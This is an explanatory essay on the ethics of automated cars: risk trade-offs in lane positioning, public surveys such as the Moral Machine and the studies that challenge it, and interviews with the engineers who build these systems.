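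Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet of automated cars makes 500 million passes a year between a cyclist and an oncoming car. If the automated car drives in the centre of its lane, each pass has a 4 in 100 million chance of seriously injuring the cyclist and a 2 in 100 million chance of seriously injuring someone in either car. Driving 20 cm further from the cyclist, and so closer to the oncoming car, lowers the cyclist's risk to 2 in 100 million and raises the risk to the cars' occupants to 3 in 100 million. At 40 cm, the cyclist's risk is 1.6 in 100 million and the occupants' risk is 5 in 100 million.

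| Position in the lane | Cyclists injured per year | People in cars injured per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 cm further from cyclists | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 40 cm further from cyclists | 8 | 25 | 33 |

On a single pass, the first 20 cm lowers the cyclist's risk by 1 in 50 million. A cyclist who met ten of these cars a day would need about 14,000 years to meet 50 million of them. Across the fleet, though, 10 fewer cyclists and 5 more people in cars suffer serious injuries every year.

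Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan compare this with bull bars, the rigid guards that some owners fit to the front of their cars. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the European Union banned bull bars because studies found that they increased the risk to vulnerable road users. The ban is a good precedent for regulating a shift of risk onto people outside the car, because regulators imposed it without being able to know which pedestrians a particular bull bar would kill.

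The bull bar example is a weaker guide to what the rule for automated cars should be. An owner can take a bull bar off, but a car has to drive somewhere in its lane, and every position puts someone at some risk. Geisslinger and colleagues also note that regulating how a car chooses its path is much more complex than banning a piece of hardware.

### How people choose safety distances

Most surveys about the ethics of automated cars have asked whom a car should hit when a crash is certain. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, by Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl, instead asked people where a car should drive when a crash is very unlikely. They surveyed 1,807 people in Germany in December 2021, a sample representative by age, gender and federal state. Each person saw one of 29 pictures of a yellow self-driving car between two other road users, and could move the car left or right in 99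 steps. The instructions explained that a collision became more likely as the car got closer to either road user, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. Red bars showed the probability of hitting each road user. The overall probability of a collision was lowest when the car was exactly in the middle.

Someone who cared only about avoiding collisions would have put the car there, and on average people did so when each neighbouring car held one person. When one of those cars held more people than the other, they moved the yellow car away from it, accepting a higher chance of a collision in return for fewer deaths if one happened. The shift was modest, about two steps for each extra person, or roughly nine when one car held five people and the other held one.

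Some of the shifts away from the middle were too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier version of *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* shows that this happened only when the fuller car was on the right. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people may have been reluctant to move the car left because German drivers have to keep a gap free for emergency vehicles between the leftmost lane and the others.

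In some versions, respondents had to imagine sitting in the yellow car, so every step away from the middle raised their own chance of dying. They still moved it, by about 1.6 steps per extra person, compared with 2.2 when the car was empty. The difference was not statistically significant. To check that people had understood the risk to themselves, Krügel and Uhl asked 108 of them in a follow-up where a collision was least likely for the yellow car, and 99 correctly chose the middle.

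This willingness surprised the researchers, because in surveys about certain death people had preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers whatever the harm to others. They suggest that people accept a small risk for someone else's sake more easily than certain death, just as a person might enter a burning building to save a child if there was a fair chance of getting out. That is plausible, but respondents risked nothing by moving a picture of a car. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the experiment with money that people lose if "their" car crashes. The respondents were also unusually attentive, since 4,104 people took the two control questions and only those who answered both correctly could continue.

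Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a lone motorist, although the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference could not have reflected cyclists' vulnerability, because every collision in the experiment killed everyone involved. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Participants in all eight gave cyclists no bonus beyond what their greater vulnerability would justify. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of an accident against its probability, and the preference for protecting oneself above all else disappeared.

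The two experiments are good evidence against a planner that minimises only the chance of a collision. They are much weaker evidence that people want anything beyond the lowest total harm. Someone trying to minimise expected deaths would also move away from the fuller car and give cyclists extra room, simply because cyclists are easier to hurt.

If passengers accept a little more risk, other people may be much safer. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran a path planner through 683 simulated scenes at junctions, merges and on a highway. They compared three versions of the planner, which minimised the risk from the automated car's perspective, the risk from other road users' perspective, and the average of the two. The perspectives differ partly because the same collision can hurt one side more, and partly because people can't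 always predict what the automated car will do. For example, a driver may not see an automated car overtaking through the blind spot, even if that car's sensors have a clear view.

The averaging planner raised the automated car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the planner that used only the car's perspective, and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The planner that left out the car's perspective produced the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car, and those road users never reacted to it, so the percentages may not hold on real streets. But the results suggest that using only the car's perspective, or leaving it out, is not a good way to reduce total risk.

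### Whether unknown victims count

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still deny that choosing a lane position means weighing lives. They could argue that nobody selects a victim, and that a change in risk of 1 in 50 million seems too small for any cyclist to complain about.

How much a cyclist's risk changes depends on how often the fleet's cars pass them. If 1 million cyclists share the 500 million passes equally, each is passed 500 times a year. Moving the cars 20 cm further away then halves each cyclist's yearly risk of a serious injury, from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. The reduction is small, but a cyclist could reasonably care about it. Nobody can know who will be injured when the engineers choose the lane position, but by the end of the year specific people will have been.

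Exposing many people to a small risk still differs morally from killing a particular person. Goodall notes that valuing the prevention of a death at $9.4 million doesn't entitle anyone to pay that sum and kill someone. Nor do most people consult the figure when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. Goodall therefore suggests that the value a car places on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Geisslinger and colleagues report that Germany's ethics commission likewise rejected sacrificing innocent people to save others, but saw no violation of human dignity in minimising the number of victims on the basis of probabilities, before anyone's identity is known.

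So comparing the numbers of victims is easier to justify when we don't know who they will be. The design still involves that comparison, and designers can make it without noticing. An engineer who keeps the car in the centre of its lane because the markings are easy to follow has implicitly chosen a position that injures 20 cyclists instead of 10.

### When a lower total leaves one group worse off

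A general duty to reduce total risk can settle some choices without moral weights. In the table above, it favours the position 20 cm from the centre, which has the lowest total. The German commission made causing less harm than human drivers a condition for licensing automated cars. But according to Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, this goal treats the car as an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, which cannot choose between different kinds of harm.

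The duty is harder to accept if one of the invented numbers changes. Suppose the same passes happen on faster roads, where collisions between cars injure three times as many people. Driving in the centre of the lane, the fleet now injures 20 cyclists and 30 people in cars, a total of 50. Driving 20 cm further out, it injures 10 cyclists and 45 people in cars, a total of 55. A designer who minimises the total will keep the cars in the centre, which spares 15 people in cars but doubles the number of injured cyclists. Some of the people this protects are the fleet's own passengers, who also benefit from the trip.

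*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a similar example from Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall but may still be unacceptable. In Koopman and Widen's own, starker example, total deaths fall by half, but the only people the cars still harm are children getting on or off school buses. Koopman and Widen regard a lower total as necessary but insufficient, and want designers to minimise or eliminate transfers of risk, especially onto vulnerable groups such as children, cyclists and road workers.

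Such a transfer can happen unintentionally. A planner might leave a longer gap behind heavy vehicles because they do more damage in a crash. Goodall points out that this could eventually lead to disproportionately more crashes with small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer. The pattern would show up only in the crash records, because each gap would look sensible on its own.

Making everyone's risk as equal as possible is not a good alternative. Geisslinger and colleagues describe a car that can either kill two people for certain or expose one of them to a 1% chance of a trivial injury and leave the other unharmed. A planner that only equalized risk would kill both. They therefore combine equality with other principles, including reducing total risk, in a single cost function.

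*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert report for the European Commission, recommended that no category of road user should face an increased risk of harm, even if the total risk falls. It also recommended that cars adapt their behaviour to "redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users", in the wording given by Mladenović (2021), a member of the group. One simple way to do that is to limit the car's speed in pedestrian zones, as an expert proposed in interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025).

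On the faster roads, the limit may not determine where the car should drive. Suppose human drivers making the same passes would injure 25 cyclists and 50 people in cars. Both positions are then safer than human driving for each group, so both respect the limit. A designer who wants to redress vulnerability would choose the position further from cyclists, while one who wants the fewest injuries would choose the centre. Moving away from the centre prevents 10 injuries to cyclists but causes 15 more to people in cars. A designer who makes that move therefore treats an injury to a cyclist as at least 1.5 times as important as one to someone in a car, while one who keeps to the centre treats it as at most 1.5 times as important.

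## What the public wants a car to do

Designers could ask the public how much more an injury to a cyclist should count than one to a passenger. Since 2015, researchers have asked millions of people what automated cars should prioritize. Krügel and Uhl asked about small risks, but most of the others used crash dilemmas in which somebody is certain to die. Designers can learn little from the crash dilemmas about where a car should drive in its lane, but more about which people the public wants it to protect, although the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask.

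### Sacrificing the passenger

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys run in the United States between June and November 2015. The 1,928 participants earned 25 cents each and came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, so they don't necessarily represent Americans as a whole.

In one survey, 182 people considered a car that could either kill its only passenger or kill ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. The researchers also asked how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. Another 451 people saw versions in which the sacrifice would save between 1 and 100 pedestrians. Approval averaged only 23% when it would save one, and rose with the number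 saved. Someone who only counted lives would be indifferent between one passenger and one pedestrian, so the low figure suggests that people tend to favour the passenger, or oppose swerving, unless the sacrifice would save enough pedestrians.

Participants were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. In a survey of 259 people, those who imagined riding with a family member still rated the sacrifice as moral, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. But when Bonnefon and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median was 19 out of 100 for a car that minimised casualties and 50 for one that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Another 267 people divided 100 points among different crash algorithms. They gave the algorithm that killed the car's own passenger to save ten people a median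 of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy.

Economists call this pattern a social dilemma. Each person would rather ride in a protective car, whatever everyone else rides in, but everyone would be safer if all cars minimised casualties. Governments often solve such problems with a rule that binds everybody, such as compulsory vaccination. But participants' average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

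Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a rule meant to save lives could lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full adoption of automated cars would prevent 20,000 deaths a year, and that requiring them to minimise casualties in dilemmas would prevent another 50. If the requirement delayed adoption by a year, 20,000 more people would die, and the requirement would take 400 years to save that many. It would take even longer if dilemmas were rarer, because the requirement would save fewer lives each year.

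The argument relies on what people said they would buy in 2015, when nobody could hail a driverless taxi. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected public feeling "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and might not last. Asking what people would buy also suits private cars better than robotaxis, whose passengers don't choose the software. Later dilemma surveys have mostly sampled online panels, students and website visitors, so they don't show whether regular robotaxi passengers would answer differently.

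Whether death is certain also matters. The preference for self-protection disappeared in Krügel and Uhl's experiments, where passengers faced only a small added risk. Those experiments are therefore more relevant to choosing a lane position than a survey about certain death. For crash dilemmas, the conflict between what people approve of and what they want for themselves is harder to dismiss. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China yes-or-no questions adapted from a trolley survey by the psychologist Joshua Greene, and their preferences were also mixed.

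### The Moral Machine

The largest survey on the subject, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), was an online game that showed players an automated car about to crash and asked what it should do. The car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would kill someone. In one scenario, the brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred and made 13 such choices per session.

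The software generated the scenarios by varying nine factors, at least two at a time. The factors included the number of people, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. About 2.3 million people made almost 40 million decisions, in ten languages and 233 countries and territories.

Each scenario varied several things at once, so you can't tell from a single answer why someone chose it. A visitor who saved the boy's group might have cared about his age, the passengers or the red light. Awad and colleagues separated these influences with conjoint analysis, a method from market research. For each factor, they calculated how often visitors spared characters with one attribute, such as youth, and subtracted how often they spared characters with the opposite attribute, averaging over everything else in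 the scenarios. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favor of the young. Visitors always spared one side or the other, so they chose the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

| Preference | Gap | Approximate share of decisions in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
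| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Respondents' own characteristics made little difference to their choices. Almost 493,000 of them gave their age, education, sex, income, politics and religious views, and none of these characteristics split them into groups with opposite preferences. For example, men and women both leaned towards sparing women, although women did so more strongly.

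Preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster covers Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for saving women and fit people, and a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. People in individualistic countries cared more about saving the greater number. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, perhaps because they see more rules broken and fewer offenders punished.

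These differences are in degree, and a carmaker could not simply base a national setting on them. Visitors found the website for themselves, so nobody knows how well they represent their countries, and some countries in the comparison had barely more than 100 respondents. Hölzer adds that too few people from African countries took part for an African cluster to emerge. Awad and colleagues defend the data by pointing out that the more a country's culture resembles that of the United States, the more its visitors answered like Americans (a correlation of 0.49). That is good evidence that people weren't clicking at random, but it doesn't show that Japanese visitors, for example, answered as most Japanese people would.

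Some of the preferences are also hard to defend. Visitors were less likely to spare a lone criminal than a lone dog, and Goodall, in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, cited this as an example of the public suggesting unethical actions. The preference for the young conflicts with the German ethics commission's ban on deciding by age. Awad and colleagues claimed only that governments should know about the results and be ready to explain a decision to depart from them, not that governments should adopt them. Bonnefon, one of the researchers, later wrote that the team had included status and fitness partly to show that nobody should follow the results blindly.

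### Adding an option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine did not let people answer that a factor shouldn't matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had created some of the preferences it recorded. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group had to choose, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. Each question concerned only one factor, unlike in the Moral Machine, which mixed them.

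When participants had to choose whom to save, their answers followed the Moral Machine's overall pattern, and 87.7% saved women over men. But when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. The effect was similar for social status, where, according to Hölzer's figures, the share who wanted to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% once equal treatment was an option. Forced choices therefore show which way people lean, but not whether they want a car to act on that preference.

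The equal-treatment option was the only answer that didn't mention killing. To fix this weakness, Bigman and Gray ran a second experiment with 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person was a man or a woman. Support for equal treatment fell, but it remained the majority choice for sex, age, fitness and status. Obeying the law was the exception among personal features, with 53.1% wanting to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

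| Choice | Forced to choose: share for the favoured side | Chose equal treatment, "treat equally" wording | Chose equal treatment, wording that mentions killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% (women) | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% (children) | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More or fewer people | 99.6% (more) | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Sources conflict over the last figure in the table, but the correct reading is that 81.6% chose to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. The paper's supplement prints these numbers the other way round. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) state in an endnote to *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* that this was a mistake, and that Bigman confirmed it to them. Hölzer relies on the reversed numbers, which would mean that the public's preference for saving the greater number largely vanishes once people can decline to choose.

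The rest of the paper supports the correction. In the first experiment, 60.0% chose to save more lives even though equal treatment was an option. Bigman and Gray say that only the answers about obeying the law differed substantially from that experiment. They would be unlikely to say this if support for equal treatment had also more than doubled when the choice was between saving more or fewer lives.

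A third experiment asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered people's age, sex and status. The car that ignored personal features was chosen by 89.9%. Bigman and Gray note that such a car is easy to build, because it only has to ignore those features or fail to detect them. They also imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. Its totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude from them that the public wants racist cars.

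### The reply from the Moral Machine's researchers

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accepted that the method affects the answers but disputed how much it had distorted theirs. They argued that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided by whatever else differed in the scenario. If millions had done so, the statistical preference for the young would have disappeared. This is correct up to a point, but it requires people to apply a consistent policy across 13 quick decisions. A slight lean towards the child when the other factors seemed balanced would still have shown up in the totals.

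They also objected to the wording of the third option. "Treat equally" sounds kind, but the same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In Bigman and Gray's second experiment, less flattering wording had cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Harsher wording might have cut it further.

The reply also included new data from a page that Moral Machine visitors could open after their 13 decisions. It had nine sliders, one for each factor. One slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle meant treating them equally. Of the visitors who saw this page, more than 99% (585,531 people) moved at least one slider, but the preferences for humans, larger numbers, the young and legal crossers remained strong. For sex, fitness, swerving and the choice between passengers and pedestrians,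 the most common position was the middle. Status was the only factor on which people's slider settings clearly contradicted their decisions. They had favoured high-status characters in the game but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

The sliders are a weaker test than they appear, because the software set each one's starting position based on the visitor's earlier decisions. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that visitors may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Someone who had just saved several children, for example, would find the age slider already near the baby, and would have to go against those choices to move it to the middle.

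Both teams found a robust preference for saving more lives, and neither found that people want a car to act on sex or social status when they can choose equal treatment instead. Their results differ mainly on age, where most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment but most people who used the sliders did not.

### What equal treatment would mean on the road

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that the respondents who chose equality mainly wanted impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should have no influence on the decision. An impartial car that must hit one of two people still needs a rule for deciding which one, such as picking at random, or staying in its lane and hitting whoever is there.

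An experiment in November 2023 tested three impartial rules for a car that must hit one of two people: take no action, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. The 102 participants considered a car with faulty brakes that could hit a child or an elderly person, a man or a woman, and a doctor or a homeless person. Each time, they could save either person or choose the impartial rule on offer. Every participant answered all nine combinations of pair and rule.

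Participants chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. They chose it most often when the rule was inaction (76%), followed by random choice (67%) and alternation (61%). Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suggest that people like inaction because it involves no deliberate decision to kill someone. Inaction also resembles the default Hölzer defends, braking in lane, although a car with failed brakes can't brake.

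Support varied even more with the people involved. Participants chose an impartial rule in 90% of the choices between a man and a woman and 74% of those between a doctor and a homeless person, but in only 41% of those between a child and an elderly person. In the other 59%, they saved the child. Support for ignoring age thus fell from 77% when the option was "treat equally", to 61% when it mentioned killing, to 41% when it described what the car would do. The last figure is imprecise because the study had only 102 participants, and the studies differed in more than their wording. But the trend suggests that many people support age equality as a principle and hesitate when they see that it may mean running over a child.

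The rules also give different results when some paths would kill more people than others. Suppose a car is heading for a mother and her child. It will kill both if it does nothing, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Inaction is impartial but needlessly kills a second person, and a random choice among all three paths would sometimes do the same. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suggest combining rules, so that the car first discards any path that kills more people than necessary and then chooses at random between the others. This would fit the public's strong preference for saving more lives. A designer misled by the survey question into implementing "equality" as a random choice among all paths would be ignoring that preference.

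### Drawings and animations

People's answers can change with the pictures they are shown, even when the wording stays the same. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed traffic scenarios to 204 people, mostly university students. Of these, 103 saw simple black-and-white drawings and 101 saw the same scenarios as 3D animations. Some scenarios involved a likely collision. Others involved ordinary driving, such as where to position the car on a narrow road with a wheelchair user on one pavement and another pedestrian on the other. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant considerations such as physical harm, vulnerability and damage to the car were to what the car should do, rather than choosing whom to save.

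In the ordinary scenarios, people who saw animations rated damage to the car lower than people who saw drawings did (3.1 against 3.8 on average), and physical harm slightly higher (3.8 against 3.6). When a collision was likely, they put more weight on a pedestrian's responsibility for causing the danger (3.6 against 3.1). Gros and colleagues interpret the results as a shift towards utilitarianism, particularly towards reducing harm.

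The evidence for that interpretation is mixed. Caring less about the car and more about injuries fits it, but blaming a pedestrian for the danger has little to do with reducing total harm. Ratings for the social status of the people involved also rose, so the animations may have made most considerations feel more pressing. They also made harmless scenes look more dangerous. Only 50% of people who watched them recognised the ordinary scenarios as non-critical, compared with 60% of those who saw drawings.

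The two groups took part about a year apart, and the animations differed from the drawings in colour, depth, detail and movement, so the experiment can't show which feature mattered. Most of the differences in ratings were small, but they would matter if someone turned survey ratings directly into weights for a cost function, as Gros and colleagues eventually hope to do. A planner built from ratings of the drawings would protect its own bodywork more than one built from ratings of the animations.

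### Whether a machine should decide at all

All these surveys assumed that the car would make the choice. Bigman and Gray asked about that assumption directly and put their answer in the title of their 2018 paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. If people dislike letting a car make such choices at all, a designer might take this as a reason to keep moral weights out of the software, however popular the weights are.

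*Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) tested whether people's aversion to machines making ethical decisions depends on how researchers ask about it. Participants in several countries saw 15 crashes in which the driver had already hit one set of people to save another, and rated each decision from one to five stars. Some were told that the driver was human and others that it was an AI. On average, participants rated the AI no lower than the human for the same choices, which suggests that they did not object to a machine making them.

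Each participant then rated their agreement with a general statement about allowing either experienced human drivers or AI to make ethical decisions, and here the aversion to AI appeared. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko attribute the difference to how people interpret the general question. In some versions, they told participants to ignore what the rest of society thinks and give only their own view. This instruction changed the answers, which suggests that people asked for their opinion of AI partly report what they believe everyone else thinks.

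The star ratings may also be unreliable. To check attention, the study included three crashes, out of 15, in which the driver hit three people to save one or two of the same age group. Almost anyone should condemn that choice, but only about 65% of participants did so consistently. In pilot interviews, some people admitted that they hadn't understood the task, and more said they had answered untruthfully because they feared monitoring. Careless or insincere answers would blur any difference between the ratings of human and AI drivers, so the study could have missed a modest aversion to AI drivers.

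Neither kind of question includes the option of a car that makes no such decisions, because any car will react in some way, as Hübner and White observed. The general question may still lead people to imagine an alternative in which nobody has to choose. The star ratings avoid this by presenting the decision as already made, which is closer to how the public would encounter it.

How a government introduces the technology may also matter. In a second experiment, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko told some participants that an imaginary government had decided to let AI make ethical decisions, and let others vote in a mock referendum that always approved the policy. Hearing about the policy improved ratings of the AI's decisions in Japan and the United States, but lowered them in Bolivia and India, where political institutions are weaker. Among people who had opposed the policy, those who voted rated the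 AI's decisions more favourably, even though they lost, while those who had the policy imposed on them rated them less favourably.

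## What engineers and companies say

Surveys have reached millions of members of the public, but researchers have interviewed only a few dozen of the people who build and regulate automated cars. Most of those interviews come from one project at the University of Basel. Milford, Elger and Shaw interviewed 24 experts working in Switzerland about the ethics of automated cars, each for about an hour (*Bearing the weight*, 2024). Milford, Malgir and colleagues gave 46 experts two crash dilemmas and then pressed them on their answers (*All things equal*, 2025).

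The two papers almost certainly share 24 participants. The 2025 sample combines a Swiss group of 24 with an international group of 22. The project's entry in the Swiss research archive SWISSUbase, *Proactive Ethical Approach to Responsible Automation (PEpp)*, lists a single round of interviews, from March 2022 to July 2023, and names both papers as results. The interviews for the 2024 paper fall within those dates. The team also deposited its material as one dataset, Elger's *Interviews on AV ethics with Swiss and international experts* (2025). The two papers therefore represent about 46 people rather than 70, and agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

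Thirty-three of the 46 participants had direct experience of developing automated cars, for example by writing their algorithms, testing them or running a company that makes them. Ten others worked on AI or automation more generally, and three for regulators. According to SWISSUbase, the team found participants with the help of a Swiss research centre for automation, and some participants then recommended others. Nearly all worked in Western countries. People who agree to discuss ethics for an hour may also think about ethics more than colleagues who decline.

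### Whether crash dilemmas deserve attention

The Swiss interviews began with open questions about what the main ethical problems were. Fifteen of the 24 experts mentioned collisions. Nine considered these a major challenge, while six thought such crashes would be too rare to take seriously. Other experts mentioned liability, privacy, congestion or the cost of using an automated car. One at first thought automated cars raised no more of an ethical issue than an iPhone does.

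Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, took a similar view to the six sceptics. He said the cars had never had to "pick between the baby stroller or the grandmother", as quoted in Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*. The blog replies that rare events add up. By one estimate, people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so a dilemma that arose once in 12 billion miles would happen 1,000 times a year.

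No single company's driving record could rule out a rate as low as one dilemma per 12 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had less than a 2% chance of encountering one in their 200 million miles. A rate of one per 67 million miles would mean about 180,000 dilemmas a year worldwide, yet Waymo's cars would still have had a 5% chance of encountering none. Chatham's experience is good evidence that an engineer will seldom see a dilemma, but weak evidence that dilemmas would be rare across a worldwide fleet.

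The rate also depends on what counts as a dilemma. The Freewheeling post describes a winter night when a rabbit ran in front of the author's family car on an icy road. The author's father ran it over rather than brake hard and risk a skid. That was an easy choice between two harms, but it would have been much harder if the rabbit had been a pedestrian.

Companies rarely discuss such choices in public. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 business and technical reports from 29 of the 66 companies that had permission to test automated cars in California in June 2020. The researchers read the reports for 21 ethical issues and checked their reading with a keyword search. More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue. None of the reports described a trolley case, although more than half of the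 238 academic articles the researchers also reviewed mentioned the trolley problem.

The companies accepted that their cars would sometimes crash. Toyota, for example, wrote that no automated system was likely to prevent crashes entirely. The companies called unusual situations "edge cases" and described how they use simulation and testing to prepare for them. This may well prevent crashes, but it doesn't settle what the car should do in the crashes that still happen. Martinho and colleagues warn that companies write these reports for investors, customers and regulators. An engineering team could have discussed crash dilemmas at length without the published reports mentioning it.

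Companies also have a commercial reason to keep quiet. Freewheeling quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that the public will criticise any principle a manufacturer announces. People will object if its cars would sacrifice their passengers, but if the cars favour their passengers, people will say the manufacturer doesn't value anyone else's life.

### Who answers for the programming

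Milford and colleagues asked the Swiss group who is morally, rather than legally, responsible for how a car behaves in a collision. Nine experts named the manufacturer. Twelve accepted that programmers and designers, including themselves, are partly responsible. One of them said engineers have a duty to speak up about safety even if they aren't allowed to do what they think best.

Five experts denied any personal responsibility, but a few of them didn't work on path planning. Four thought nobody should hold individual programmers responsible. One of the four said it would go too far to blame a 23-year-old fresh out of education who had programmed one part of the system. Some experts may belong to more than one of these groups, and others gave no clear answer, so the experts did not split evenly between the 12 who accepted responsibility and those who rejected it.

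When the interviewers asked the experts whether their personal moral framework would be suitable for programming a car's behaviour in collisions, eight said no, four were unsure and two said yes. One expert thought their framework would be sufficient but not ideal, because they were too "aggressive" and "risk taking". Only one expert described having actively thought through the basis of their moral views, and 11 traced their sense of right and wrong to their upbringing.

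Another expert, who programs automated cars, would refuse to program a response to a crash dilemma without clear guidelines. That is understandable, but the car's reaction will then depend on weights or training data that somebody chose for other purposes.

Seventeen of the 24 experts wanted an external ethical framework, and 13 thought that programmers would find one helpful. One said that a scientist whose algorithm turned out to have killed people would feel bad, and would be happy to follow a guideline. The interviewers may have raised these numbers by asking the experts whether their own morals were good enough before asking about a framework. A guideline also relieves programmers of some responsibility, so they have a reason to want one even if it doesn't make the cars drive better. The experts disagreed about who should issue the guideline.

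A smaller Swedish study, the bachelor's thesis *Finding differences in perspectives between designers and engineers to develop trustworthy AI* (Larsson and Jönelid, 2023), reached a different result. It drew on interviews with three engineers and three designers. The designers specialised in user experience or information systems. Both groups thought there were already enough frameworks and laws, but that projects ignored or misunderstood them. They wanted schools or employers to teach the existing ones.

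The two studies may not conflict. The Swedish interviews covered trustworthy AI in general, and the participants could rely on European Union guidelines and law. The Swiss interviews were about collisions, for which Switzerland had no ethical guidelines at the time. Someone could reasonably think the general rules are adequate and still want to know how a car should choose between two people. The Swedish study had only six interviews, though, so its result may not hold for engineers and designers elsewhere.

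### Answers to two crash dilemmas

For the 2025 paper, Milford and colleagues interviewed experts about two hypothetical crashes. In the first, an automated car comes round a blind bend, finds two pedestrians in the road and has to hit one of them. The interviewers gave no details about either pedestrian and asked what the experts would want to know before programming the car's response. In the second, a boulder falls in front of a car travelling at speed. The car can hit the boulder and kill its occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian.

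After an expert answered, the interviewer changed the story to see whether the answer would change. They might add people to the car or the pavement, change someone's age, say that one of the people was pregnant, or put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road. Thirteen experts kept their original opinion in both crashes, and eight changed it in both. Six changed it only in the crash involving two pedestrians, and two only in the one involving a boulder. Eleven wavered without settling on a new view, and the remaining six avoided answering. The experts gave five main kinds of reason for changing or keeping their opinions.

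| Reason | Experts | Example of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 17 | Hit one person rather than several |
| Road rules | 10 | Stay off the pavement, even if the occupant dies |
| Responsibility | 10 | People who travel by car accept a risk that pedestrians don't |
| Personal character | 5 | Spare the person who is more valuable to society |
| Protecting the occupant | 3 | Save the people in the car, whoever is outside |

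Some experts gave more than one reason, so the groups overlap. The 17 include everyone who discussed numbers of lives, even those who weren't persuaded by them. Of the experts quoted in the paper on this point, eight changed their opinion in favour of saving more people, and seven leaned that way without committing. One rejected the idea, comparing it to killing a healthy person to give their organs to ten others.

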